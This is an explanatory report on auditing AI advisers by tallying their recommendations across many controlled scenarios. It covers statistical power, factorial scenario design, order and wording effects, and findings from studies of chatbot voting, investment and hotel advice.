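# Auditing AI Advisers by the Choices They Make Rather Than the Words They Use

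## What does it mean to audit an adviser's choices instead of its wording?

An AI adviser is a system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, that recommends one of several courses of action to a person or an organisation. People ask such systems which fund to buy, which hotel to book or which party to vote for. To audit an adviser by its choices, an auditor asks it many such questions, each with a known list of possible answers, records which answer it recommends each time, and estimates from the tally what it tends to favour. The auditor sets aside the wording of the replies (their tone, phrasing, caveats and stated reasons) or studies it separately.

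Managers already use advice of this kind in decisions about people's jobs. *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, cites a 2025 survey of more than 1,300 managers by the careers site Resume Builder. In that survey, 94 per cent of managers used AI tools to assess the people who report to them, and one in five of those let the AI make final decisions with no human review.

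An adviser's choices need to be judged separately from its wording because a language model can write a fair-sounding case for almost any option. Suppose a saver asks about two funds, one charging 1 per cent a year and the other 0.2 per cent. Two replies could weigh both funds and include the same suitable caveats, yet lean towards different funds. A reader who grades the prose would give both replies the same mark, but on €10,000 growing at 5 per cent a year before costs, the more expensive fund would leave the saver roughly €8,400 worse off after thirty years. Asking the system about its principles is no substitute for checking its choices, since the two can differ.

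A single answer reveals little about an adviser's preferences. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the question of which airlines have the best reputation for punctuality. The answer lists Delta, Alaska and Hawaiian, then Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways, with a plausible reason for each. Few readers would object to a list that starts with three American carriers. But the researchers put more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, from running shoes to weekend destinations, to versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Across the answers, GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American brands and places. DeepSeek, developed in China, was more balanced, though it also had a detectable geographic tilt. The patterns held whether the imagined user was short of money, keen on new technology or worried about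 the environment.

### Terms and notation

A scenario is a described situation in which the adviser has to choose or recommend. For example, a 45-year-old with a steady income and no debts wants to invest €10,000 in one of two funds. The option set is the fixed list from which the adviser must choose, here the two funds. The notation p(a|s) means the probability that the adviser chooses option a when given scenario s. People outside the company that runs the adviser normally can't look up this probability, so the auditor presents the scenario n times and divides the number of times the adviser chooses a by n. This fraction, called the choice share, is an estimate of p(a|s).

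The decision vector lists how often the adviser picks each option in every scenario of the audit. Suppose an audit has only two scenarios. In the fund scenario, the adviser picks the more expensive fund 54 per cent of the time and the cheaper one 46 per cent. In the travel scenario, it picks the three hotels 20, 70 and 10 per cent of the time. Its decision vector is then (0.54, 0.46, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The vector for a serious audit has hundreds of entries. The entries for each scenario add up to one, so a scenario with k options contributes k − 1 independent numbers.

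An effect vector measures how much each feature of a scenario changes the adviser's choices. Suppose the auditor keeps the client and both funds as they are but raises one fund's annual fee from 0.2 to 1 per cent, and the share of replies that recommend this fund drops from 0.80 to 0.54. The estimated effect of the fee increase is −0.26. Doing the same for past returns, the fund's position in the list and the client's age gives one number for each attribute, and these numbers form the effect vector. An effect vector can carry over, to some degree, to situations outside the audit, whereas a decision vector is tied to the scenarios that produced it. Two auditors who wrote different scenarios can't compare their decision vectors entry by entry, even if they tested the same adviser.

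"Decision vector" is not a settled term. Researchers in this area speak of choice shares, revealed preferences (economists' name for preferences inferred from what someone picks) or audited effects. Rienecker and colleagues write of "preferences" and "choice sets", and they construct their choice sets differently. They let the adviser answer freely, then have a second language model extract the top five recommendations. The second model does this five times, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A decision vector is unrelated to the vectors inside a neural network, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. An auditor can write down a decision vector without access to the model's internals.

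### How many replies it takes

A language model generates text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question asked twice can therefore end in two different recommendations. (Some services turn the randomness down almost to nothing. Repeating a question then mostly returns the same answer, and the auditor has to get variety from many different scenarios instead.)

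Now take an adviser that recommends the high-fee fund in 540 of 1,000 independent queries, where a neutral adviser would recommend it in 500. Is that a tilt or luck? The standard error of a choice share, the typical distance between the share in a sample and the true probability, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. The observed share is 4 points above neutral, or about 2.5 standard errors. A neutral adviser would land that far from 500, in either direction, in a little more than one in a hundred such audits. This is decent evidence of a tilt, but the size of the tilt is still fairly uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share runs from about 51 to 57 per cent.

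A single recommendation of the high-fee fund is almost no evidence of a tilt, because the tilted adviser makes it with probability 0.54 and the neutral one with probability 0.50, a ratio of only 1.08. Ten replies hardly help, because the tilted adviser would pick the high-fee fund six or more times in 48 per cent of such trials, and the neutral one would do so in 38 per cent. A customer, or a journalist who spends an afternoon testing, could not tell the two apart, however carefully they read the replies. But the difference is large at the scale on which people use chatbots. If a million savers asked, the tilted adviser would recommend the high-fee fund to about 40,000 more of them than the neutral one would.

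Even 1,000 queries is a fairly small sample. An auditor who uses the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would miss a true 4-point tilt in more than a quarter of audits of that size. Detecting it four times in five takes about 1,200 queries. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, detecting a 1-point tilt as reliably would take nearly 20,000.

This calculation assumes that the queries are independent and that an unbiased adviser would recommend the more expensive fund about 500 times out of 1,000. For the queries to be independent, each has to start a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Even then, a thousand queries with the same wording may measure only the response to that wording. The auditor has to justify the figure of 500 separately, because it doesn't come from the data. One way is to give the more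 expensive fund an extra service that makes up for its fee, then check that human advisers split evenly between the two. If the more expensive fund were simply worse, a good adviser would never recommend it, and 540 recommendations out of 1,000 would be clear evidence of a serious problem without a statistical test.

A matching total can also hide wrong recommendations. If the more expensive fund is right for 500 clients and the cheaper one is right for another 500, an adviser that gives every client the wrong fund still recommends the more expensive one 500 times. Auditors therefore calculate the shares separately for each scenario. If they find a tilt, these counts can't show on their own whether it serves someone other than the client.

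### Where the method comes from

Civil-rights investigators were auditing choices instead of wording long before chatbots existed. Since the 1960s, they have sent matched pairs of people, one white and one black, to ask about the same flat or the same job. Landlords and employers rarely admit to discriminating, and a polite refusal sounds the same whatever the reason, so the investigators compare the two people's outcomes instead of relying on the explanations they were given.

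The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan turned this into a large field experiment, which they published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly assigning each a name typical of either white Americans or African Americans. The résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, the others 6.45 per cent. With roughly 2,400 résumés in each group, the gap of 3.2 percentage points is about four standard errors. The effect of the name shows only in the aggregate, because any one firm that called Emily and not Lakisha may have had other reasons, or may have stopped reading before it reached Lakisha's résumé.

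Ten years later, in *Auditing Algorithms*, Christian Sandvig and three co-authors proposed applying the method to online platforms. One of their examples was SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which had placed the airline's own flights high on travel agents' screens. They argued that reading a platform's code would often not be enough, because its behaviour also depends on the data it processes, and they described several ways to test a platform from outside. The one closest to the audits in this report is the "sock puppet" audit, in which a program poses as many different users and records what each one sees.

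In one respect, an AI adviser is much easier to audit than an employer, because an auditor can give it the same scenario thousands of times and calculate how often it makes each choice. Bertrand and Mullainathan could send each firm only a handful of résumés before someone became suspicious, so they measured a labour market rather than individual firms.

### A test with a known right answer

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did something close to this before the general election of 29 October 2025. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how staff used the political statements from two established online voting aids to build voter profiles, each matching the positions of a particular party. They gave the profiles to four well-known chatbots, asked for the top three parties to vote for, and checked whether the advice fitted the party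 behind each profile.

The authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat with 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, according to *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025). The profiles make the test valuable because for most advice nobody can say what the correct recommendation would have been. With a profile copied from the positions of the Christian Democrats (CDA), the best match is obviously the CDA.

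The chatbots often failed to recommend the party that matched the profile. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in its press release *AP warns* (2025) that in over 56 per cent of cases the top recommendation was one of two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the figure exceeded 80 per cent. D66, SP, VVD and PvdD came first much less often, and BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never did, even when the profile matched their views exactly.

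If the profiles were spread evenly over the fifteen parties that had won seats at the previous election, a sound adviser would have put the two parties first in about 13 per cent of cases, not 56 per cent. With a thousand queries, the standard error would be about one point, so chance doesn't explain the gap, and the exact number of profiles hardly matters. The pooled figure hides differences between the chatbots. If all four answered equally many questions and one of them exceeded 80 per cent, the other three averaged somewhat under half, which is still far too high.

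The authority calls the pattern a *stofzuigereffect*, or vacuum-cleaner effect. Most left-progressive profiles end up at GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-conservative ones at the PVV, while the centre nearly disappears. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model of this kind may choose a party that fits the right side of the spectrum and "seems like a safe choice". The two parties also led in the forecasts, so perhaps the chatbots named whatever their training text mentioned most. But that would not easily explain why JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage, came up surprisingly often.

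None of this shows that anyone intended the tilt. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the authority itself found the chatbots clearly biased, but "not deliberately" so. The authority also says that no one can find out why a voter receives particular advice, because the chatbots and their underlying models are not transparent. That may be right about their inner workings, but it is too pessimistic about finding what changes the advice. An auditor could change one answer in a profile at a time, say on nitrogen rules or asylum, and measure how often the recommended party changes. The results would form an effect vector, and the test needs no more access than the authority already had.

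### A test without one

For many questions no profile supplies the right answer, so the auditor can only compare advisers with one another and observe how each responds when the facts change. The INSEAD study did this by giving eight models variants of one dilemma, in which a colleague in a responsible position shows signs of possible impairment. The variants were set in healthcare, aviation, finance, legal services, IT, construction and public transit, and they differed in the level of risk, the strength of the evidence and whether a duty to report applied. The two options were to handle the matter informally or to escalate it through the institution's formal channels.

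The advisers disagreed widely. Mistral's model, in its standard mode, never recommended escalation, even when patients or aircraft might be at risk. Google's Gemini moved towards formal intervention more sharply than almost any other model as the stakes rose.

INSEAD Knowledge sums up such differences as four "advisory personalities", a label that combines how the models word their advice with what they recommend. An audit of choices separates the two. ChatGPT gave the longest and most structured replies, and DeepSeek wrote in legal terms about liability and fitness for duty, but these are differences in wording. Mistral's model never escalated, and that choice determines whether anybody hears about an impaired pilot. Wording and choice can also conflict. When ChatGPT did recommend a formal report to human resources, it presented this as routine procedure, so a manager who judged by the tone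 might have missed how serious a step it was.

The findings on what changed the advice form a rough effect vector. Potential physical harm had the strongest and most consistent effect. Escalation was substantially more common in aviation and healthcare than in finance or legal work, even when the consequences for the organisation were just as grave. An explicit duty to report made no material difference once the risk level was fixed. Few people would have guessed this from the replies, some of which frequently mentioned policy and accountability. The finding gives a manager at a bank with a strict reporting duty reason to worry, because staff there have a real obligation to report problems that pose no physical danger.

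The article does not give the number of queries or any model's escalation rate apart from Mistral's zero, and it describes only four of the eight models. The number of queries matters a lot for a claim such as "never", because when an event fails to occur in n independent trials, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Zero escalations in 30 queries would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent, and zero in 300 with a rate of 1 per cent. A rate stuck at zero also hides any sensitivity below the threshold for escalation. Mistral's model may have leaned slightly further towards escalating with each increase in risk without ever doing so, and a question with two possible answers can't detect that.

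When the researchers switched Mistral's model to its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, its advice in a high-stakes aviation scenario changed from informal handling to immediate escalation. Gemini's advice shifted similarly in some contexts. An auditor therefore needs to treat the standard and thinking modes as separate advisers, each with its own decision vector, and state in the report which mode was tested.

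## How are scenarios with fixed options built?

To learn what influences an adviser's recommendations, an auditor has to write scenarios in which the possible causes vary independently. For example, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026), an audit from Bond University in Australia, used 1,000 invented clients, each with US$200,000 to invest. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each advised every client five times, choosing one of three portfolios each time, which produced 15,000 recommendations.

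### Choosing the decision and fixing the options

The auditor first picks a decision narrow enough that a program can extract the answer from the reply. Agliata and Hasso instructed the model to begin with "Portfolio A", "Portfolio B" or "Portfolio C", and they used only the first eleven characters of each reply. They also told it not to refuse, send the client elsewhere for advice or call the portfolios equivalent. All 15,000 replies followed these instructions. The format leaves no room for the model to ask a question first, as a careful human adviser might have done with some of these clients.

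Often the auditor also has to isolate one stage of a longer process. A booking assistant finds hotels, makes a shortlist and then picks one. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, gave twelve models ready-made lists of five hotels, so the study audited only the final pick. A hotel can also lose the booking because the assistant never finds it, but studying that would have meant dealing with search results that change from day to day.

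The three portfolios in the investment audit held 30, 60 and 90 per cent equities, with the rest in bonds. Their expected returns were 5.5, 7 and 9 per cent a year. The prompt also gave two measures of risk: annual volatility (how widely returns fluctuate) of 6, 11 and 16 per cent, and worst historical losses of 16, 34 and 50 per cent. All three portfolios consisted of globally diversified index funds and charged the same annual fee of 0.5 per cent, so the model had only to weigh risk against return. Because the fee never varied, the results can't show whether fees affect the advice. With only three options, the audit can also miss small differences in advice. A model that would otherwise have suggested 65 per cent equities for men and 60 per cent for women would probably recommend the 60 per cent portfolio to both.

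Agliata and Hasso's paper calls the portfolios conservative, balanced and aggressive, but the prompt identified them only by letter. Because the prompt described the client's risk tolerance as conservative, moderate or aggressive, a model given descriptive labels could have matched "aggressive" to "aggressive" without weighing returns against losses. Real product names cause a different problem. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 567,000 samples and found that language models clearly favoured certain products, such as Apple and Microsoft shares, even after attempts to remove the bias. If one portfolio had carried a famous fund company's name, auditors could not have told whether a model chose it for that name or for its returns and losses.

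Even invented names can have some influence on choices. Baig and colleagues gave their hotels neutral names such as Hotel Arden and Hotel Bellmore, drawn at random from a pool of forty, and still found a small but statistically clear effect of the name. It did little harm, because no name appeared with low prices or high ratings more often than expected by chance. In the investment audit, by contrast, Portfolio A was always the safest and always came first, so a model that habitually picked the first option would look cautious. That could distort comparisons between models, but it matters less for comparisons between clients, since every client had the same list.

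### Attributes that may matter and attributes that must not

Next, the auditor lists the facts that will vary, called attributes, and the values each can take, called levels. Agliata and Hasso sorted their attributes into three groups.

| Group | Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Risk tolerance | conservative, moderate, aggressive |
| Financial | Time horizon | 5, 15, 30 years |
| Financial | Goal | retirement, house deposit, education |
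| Financial | Annual income | $50,000, $120,000, $300,000 |
| Life-cycle | Age | 28, 45, 62 |
| Life-cycle | Family status | single without dependants, married with dependants, divorced with dependants |
| Life-cycle | Employment | salaried, self-employed, gig or contract |
| Demographic | Gender | male, female |
| Demographic | Ethnicity | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino |

The sorting follows goals-based investing, which gives each of a client's goals its own portfolio, suited to the goal's time horizon and to how serious a shortfall would be. Under this approach, the financial attributes should affect the recommendation, but gender and ethnicity should not once the financial facts are known. The prompt conveyed gender and ethnicity through the client's name, such as Michael Anderson, Keisha Washington or Mei Wang. Each combination had only one name, so an effect of ethnicity can't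 be distinguished from an effect of the particular names.

The life-cycle group shows how much depends on the auditor's judgement. Agliata and Hasso used only two groups in a May 2026 preprint of the same paper. They classed age as financially relevant and family status and employment as irrelevant, so any effect of the latter two would have been a sign of bias. In the final version, published in June, all three attributes may be relevant. A safer portfolio for a client with dependants would therefore be evidence of bias under the earlier scheme but could be good advice under the later one. Either scheme is defensible, but an auditor should commit to one before seeing the results. Baig and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and stored a cryptographic hash of them, a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

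An effect of gender is also hard to interpret if the scenario leaves out facts that gender might stand in for. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 pieces of advice from GPT-4o for imaginary Indian clients whose income and assets were not stated. GPT-4o had to estimate them, and in the main comparison its estimates of initial resources were 60 per cent higher for men than for comparable women. Cautious advice to a woman might then result from a sexist guess about her wealth, or from a different standard for women of the same wealth. The auditor has to state the client's wealth to separate these two explanations.

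Mahajan's audit usefully includes an "unspecified" level for several attributes, which shows what the model assumes when the client doesn't say. In the part of the audit without caste or district, GPT-4o's average estimate of monthly income was about 37,000 rupees for employed clients, 300 for unemployed clients and 1,000 for clients whose employment was unspecified. The model therefore treated clients with unspecified employment almost as if they were unemployed, which a comparison of only employed and unemployed clients would not have shown.

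A client's country may also affect a model's advice. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI for Finance* that models' scores for a user's risk appetite shifted with the user's country or gender, though neither should enter the calculation. Agliata and Hasso could not test the effect of country because all their clients were based in the United States.

### From 17,496 possible clients to 1,000

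Seven of the nine attributes have three levels, gender has two and ethnicity has four, so the number of possible clients is

3⁷ × 2 × 4 = 17,496.

A full factorial design uses every combination of attribute levels. Each level then occurs equally often with every level of every other attribute, so when the auditor compares all the women with all the men, the other differences between clients cancel out. With three models and five replies per client, this would have taken 262,440 queries. A full factorial was infeasible for the hotel audit because its seven attributes allow 432 different hotels, which can form more than 120 billion lists of five.

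A fractional factorial design uses a selection of the combinations in which the attributes remain uncorrelated. Suppose an auditor varies only risk tolerance, time horizon and gender, with two levels each. The full design has eight clients, but four are enough to balance every pair of attributes:

| Client | Risk tolerance | Horizon | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 5 years | woman |
| 2 | low | 30 years | man |
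| 3 | high | 5 years | man |
| 4 | high | 30 years | woman |

Testing only four of the eight clients can make an adviser look biased when it isn't. An adviser might ignore gender and recommend the equity-heavy portfolio only to clients who have both a high tolerance and a long horizon. Only the fourth of these four clients qualifies, so half of the women and none of the men get that portfolio, and the auditor reports a gender effect that doesn't exist. With all eight clients, the share would have been one in four for both genders. Statisticians call this problem aliasing. In the smaller design, the effect of gender can't be separated from the interaction of the other two attributes, which is the extra effect they have in combination. Larger fractions can separate the main effects from such two-way interactions.

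Agliata and Hasso describe their 1,000 clients as a fractional factorial and as a "random, orthogonal sample", where orthogonal means uncorrelated. Attributes drawn purely at random are only roughly uncorrelated, but with 1,000 clients the chance correlation between two attributes is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, which is small enough to ignore or correct in the analysis. Random drawing also avoids the systematic mix-up in the four-client example.

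Each client in such a sample is used in nine comparisons at once. The same 1,000 clients divide into roughly 500 women and 500 men, about 333 people at each income level, and about 250 of each ethnicity. An auditor who instead took one client and changed one attribute at a time would need new queries for each attribute, and would learn its effect only for that client. However, the more attributes an auditor combines, the fewer clients share them all. The sample should contain about 125 Black women, of whom only around 14 are 62 years old and do gig or contract work.

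Hand-written clients make it much harder to separate the effects of different attributes. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, from King's Business School, describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. The nine attributes in the Bond audit involve eighteen separate differences between levels, and an auditor needs at least nineteen different clients to estimate them all, however many advisers judge each one. But no professional would choose portfolios for 1,000 fictional clients, and using ten made it possible to compare the models directly with professionals. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios.

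Market researchers and political scientists call designs like these conjoint experiments. In the typical version, according to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a respondent chooses between two or more profiles, such as political candidates or job applicants, whose attributes the researcher randomises jointly from a distribution specified in advance. The hotel audit fits this description. Its five hotels differ in price, guest rating, number and age of reviews, chain membership, replies from the management and an eco-certificate, so an auditor can learn what a hotel gains from a lower price. Agliata and Hasso also call their audit a conjoint experiment, but they kept the options fixed and varied the client, which shows who gets which advice. Baig and colleagues varied the client as well as the hotels, presenting them to a business traveller, a family on a budget and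 a couple concerned about sustainability.

### Options that no one should choose

Some scenarios include what economists call a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, two hotels might be the same except that one costs $249 and has a guest rating of 3.9, while the other costs $129 and has a rating of 4.7. Choosing the first is an error whatever the traveller's tastes or the adviser's priorities, so auditors can use such scenarios to check that the adviser reads and compares the options at all.

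The error rate also helps interpret the other results. An adviser that picks the dominated hotel in 20 per cent of two-hotel checks behaves as if it were guessing 40 per cent of the time, since half of its guesses would be right by luck. If it guesses as often in the main audit, an attribute that moves the choices it doesn't guess by 10 percentage points will move the recorded shares by only 6, so a small gender effect would be weak evidence of fairness.

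In the hotel audit, some randomly drawn lists included a dominated hotel or one that dominated the others. As a check, Baig and colleagues dropped all such lists and found that the effects of rating and price, each around 30 percentage points, changed by only about 2.4 points. They also asked each model twenty times what Green Key certification is, to check that it could explain the least familiar item on the list.

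None of the three portfolios dominates another, since a higher expected return always comes with more risk. Agliata and Hasso judged competence by whether the models responded to the financial attributes. They could also have checked whether the models rejected a copy of Portfolio B that charged 1.5 per cent a year instead of 0.5. That copy would have had to appear in separate scenarios, because experiments on consumers have shown that an inferior option can draw choices towards the option it most resembles.

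### What moved the investment advice

The models were fairly consistent. Gemini gave the same recommendation all five times for 91.5 per cent of the clients, GPT for 89.2 per cent and Claude for 83 per cent. None switched between the safest and the riskiest portfolio for the same client. Some of the inconsistency may be due to timing rather than randomness, because Agliata and Hasso collected the first reply on 8 May 2026 and the other four on 28 May. Claude recommended the safest portfolio 31.5 per cent of the time in the preprint, which appeared between those dates, and 27.8 per cent of the time in the final paper.

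Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the most influence on all three models' recommendations. To rank the attributes, Agliata and Hasso measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the recommendations when they removed each attribute in turn. Risk tolerance scored between about 5,000 and 7,100 and time horizon between 4,500 and 5,500, while the client's goal scored less than 190 and income less than 160. Every model recommended safer portfolios to older clients and clients with dependants, even though the prompt already stated their risk tolerance and time horizon. GPT and Gemini recommended less risk to clients saving for education than to those saving for retirement, while Claude recommended more.

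Gender and ethnicity had much smaller effects. Neither had a detectable effect on GPT's recommendations. Claude recommended somewhat riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, and Gemini recommended somewhat safer ones to Black, Asian and Hispanic clients than to White clients.

Both findings are less secure than they look. The tests for each model use 5,000 replies, five for each of 1,000 clients, and when a model repeats itself nine times out of ten, the four extra replies add little information. Agliata and Hasso describe a correction for this only in the analysis that pools the models. If the five replies were exact copies, the test statistics would be five times too large. Gemini's statistic for ethnicity would fall from 10.1 to about 2, below the usual threshold of 7.8, and Claude's for gender would fall from 15.3 to about 3.1, below the threshold of 3.8. The replies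 aren't exact copies, so the correct values lie somewhere in between. In the preprint, which used one reply per client, neither attribute had a significant effect in any model. Even if the statistics are divided by five, the effects of age and family status mostly remain significant, and those of risk tolerance and time horizon easily do.

An auditor with a budget of 5,000 queries per model would usually do better to draw more clients and repeat only a few. Baig and colleagues drew 3,024 different lists for the main part of their audit and repeated just 108 of them, five times each. Eight of the eleven models in that check gave the same answer every time they saw the same list.

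To illustrate the size of the effects, Agliata and Hasso used their statistical model to estimate how likely each adviser was to recommend the riskiest portfolio to one client. He is a single, salaried White man of 45 with a moderate risk tolerance and an income of $300,000, who is saving for retirement in 30 years. They chose him because he is close to the line between two portfolios, where any influence is easiest to see. The other rows change one attribute at a time.

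| Client | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3.9% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| Woman | 4.3% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Black | 3.6% | 28.5% | 18.4% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 2.9% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Asian | 3.2% | 27.8% | 17.2% |
| Aged 28 | 8.6% | 55.3% | 26.3% |
| Aged 62 | 1.9% | 34.5% | 5.3% |
| Married with dependants | 1.6% | 19.7% | 9.9% |

For this client, the choice of model matters more than any demographic attribute. Switching from GPT to Gemini raises the probability by almost 33 points, while the largest effect of ethnicity is about 10 points. In the table, being a woman adds 5.8 points with Claude and 5.4 with Gemini, so Claude is probably not the only model that responds to gender. In the pooled analysis, the effects of gender and ethnicity did not differ significantly between the models.

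GPT's most frequent recommendation matched Gemini's for 94.2 per cent of the 1,000 clients, but matched Claude's for only 74.4 per cent. Where Claude and GPT differed, Claude recommended the riskier portfolio to 253 clients and the safer one to three. Yet for the man in the table, Gemini was more than twice as likely as Claude to recommend the riskiest portfolio, so a single label such as "cautious" or "bold" would not accurately describe any of the three models.

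The results that show no effect also have limits. Agliata and Hasso calculated that, for GPT, the audit had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gender effect only if the effect was large enough to raise a client's probability of a riskier recommendation from 50 to 60 per cent. The audit could easily have missed smaller effects, and the calculation is optimistic because of the repeated replies.

### Invented clients and real ones

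Agliata and Hasso acknowledge the main weakness of their design. Complete, uniform profiles let them trace a difference in advice to a particular attribute, but real clients leave things out, mention them in any order and call themselves "a bit risk-averse" instead of choosing one of three levels. A name may also add little to a prompt that already states risk tolerance, horizon, income and goal. The weak effects of ethnicity are therefore little evidence of how the model behaves in conversations where it has to guess missing details.

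Invented clients also come in unrealistic proportions. In a balanced design, one client in 27 is a 28-year-old saving for retirement with a five-year horizon. The auditor can exclude such clients, but age, goal and horizon then become correlated, which makes their effects harder to separate. The mix of clients also affects how often the adviser recommends each portfolio overall. Suppose an adviser recommends the safest portfolio to 90 per cent of cautious clients and 10 per cent of everyone else. If a third of the clients are cautious, as in a balanced design, the overall share is 37 per cent. At a bank where 60 per cent of clients are cautious, it is 58 per cent. An auditor who has records of who asks for advice can draw the clients in realistic proportions or reweight the results.

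The client's own words are harder to replace. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," the economist Taha Choukhmane told MIT Sloan. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2. The model recommended more equities in response to men's requests than to women's. To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". The label accounted for about a third of the gap in diversified equity funds. The other two-thirds remained when the label was the same, so it came from differences in what men and women had written.

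An auditor who invents the clients and changes only the name or the label can't detect those two-thirds. They may not be a fault in the advice, since people who ask for different things may deserve different answers. Invented prompts can also make an adviser look better than it is in ordinary use. When Choukhmane and colleagues wrote an "academic" prompt with full financial details and an explicit reference to life-cycle planning, GPT-5.2 relied less on rules of thumb and recommended smoother spending over a lifetime.

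Some material for realistic scenarios is public. The Dutch data protection authority took the political statements for its voter profiles from existing voting aids. WildChat, a dataset released in 2024, contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them. An auditor can search such records for conversations in which someone is deciding between options, note which facts people give and omit, and replace the names and figures with blanks to be filled at random. Choukhmane and colleagues did something similar with their survey, matching each simulated person with a request from someone of similar age, income and employment, then inserting the simulated person's figures.

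Real requests contain private information, and the people who agree to share their conversations may not be typical. The requests also rarely include a fixed list of options, so the auditor has to add one or interpret free text. Choukhmane and colleagues used a second language model to turn the advice into numbers, which could introduce further errors.

Agliata and Hasso propose making the scenarios more like real conversations in steps. An auditor could withhold one financial attribute at a time, rewrite the same facts as a short biography, or ask what percentage to invest in equities instead of offering three portfolios. If a client's name had a larger effect when the risk tolerance was missing, that would be good evidence that the complete profile had been masking the effect.

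## How is the effect of phrasing separated from the choice?

An adviser's answer depends partly on features of the question that have nothing to do with the client, such as which fund the auditor listed first. If an audit asks each question in only one form, its results mix these influences with the adviser's preference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg re-examined earlier research on the moral views of language models and found that biases in how the options were presented had confounded the results.

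The main influences, and the usual ways of dealing with them, are these:

| Source of variation | Example | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "plans to retire in 15 years" or "has 15 years left until retirement" | writes several wordings of each scenario (a paraphrase set) |
| Option order | the high-fee fund comes first or second | asks in every order, or draws the order at random |
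| Option labels | A and B, or 1 and 2 | gives each option each label equally often |
| Answer format | a letter, a yes or no, a rating, free text | uses more than one format and compares the results |
| Language | English or Dutch | translates the scenarios and reports each language separately |
| Sampling randomness | the same prompt, sent twice | repeats some queries in new conversations |

Averaging over order and labels makes sense because they carry no information about the client. But a gap between languages is a finding about the adviser and should not be averaged out, because a Dutch saver gets only the Dutch advice.

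### Asking every pair in both orders

Suppose an adviser recommends the high-fee fund in 62 per cent of queries that list it first and in 46 per cent of those that list it second. The average of the two shares, 54 per cent, estimates the adviser's preference, and their difference, 16 percentage points, measures the effect of order. An auditor who always listed the high-fee fund first would have reported a preference 12 points above an even split instead of 4.

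k options can be listed in k! orders, so three portfolios have 6 and five hotels have 120. The auditor can draw an order at random for each query, or rotate the list so that each option appears in each position once every k queries. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) used every order for most questions, but no more than 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. The facts about each option also have an order, so *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) used four versions of each problem, combining two orders of the attributes with two orders of the options.

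Researchers usually report order effects as a flip rate, the percentage of questions on which the choice changes when the order does. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested twelve models, most of them "System One" models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. Swapping two options changed between 0.0 and 72.6 per cent of choices, depending on the model. All but one of the models that score the options directly stayed below 10 per cent, and the highest rates came from general-purpose models that had to answer with a letter. (A model that always answered "A" would have a flip rate of 100 per cent.)

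Some answers would change even if the same request were sent twice, so a flip rate needs a baseline. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested the System One model Jev on political science data. Reversing the order of the options changed the winner in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. When the researchers repeated 493 requests exactly, only 1.4 per cent of the winners changed, so the order probably caused most of the flips.

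An auditor apparently can't measure a model's order bias once and subtract it from then on. Jev's vendor reports that Jev leans towards the first option, but in the first of those two studies it leaned towards the second, and in the other it had almost no net lean. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the direction can also depend on the answer format. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly, and towards the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

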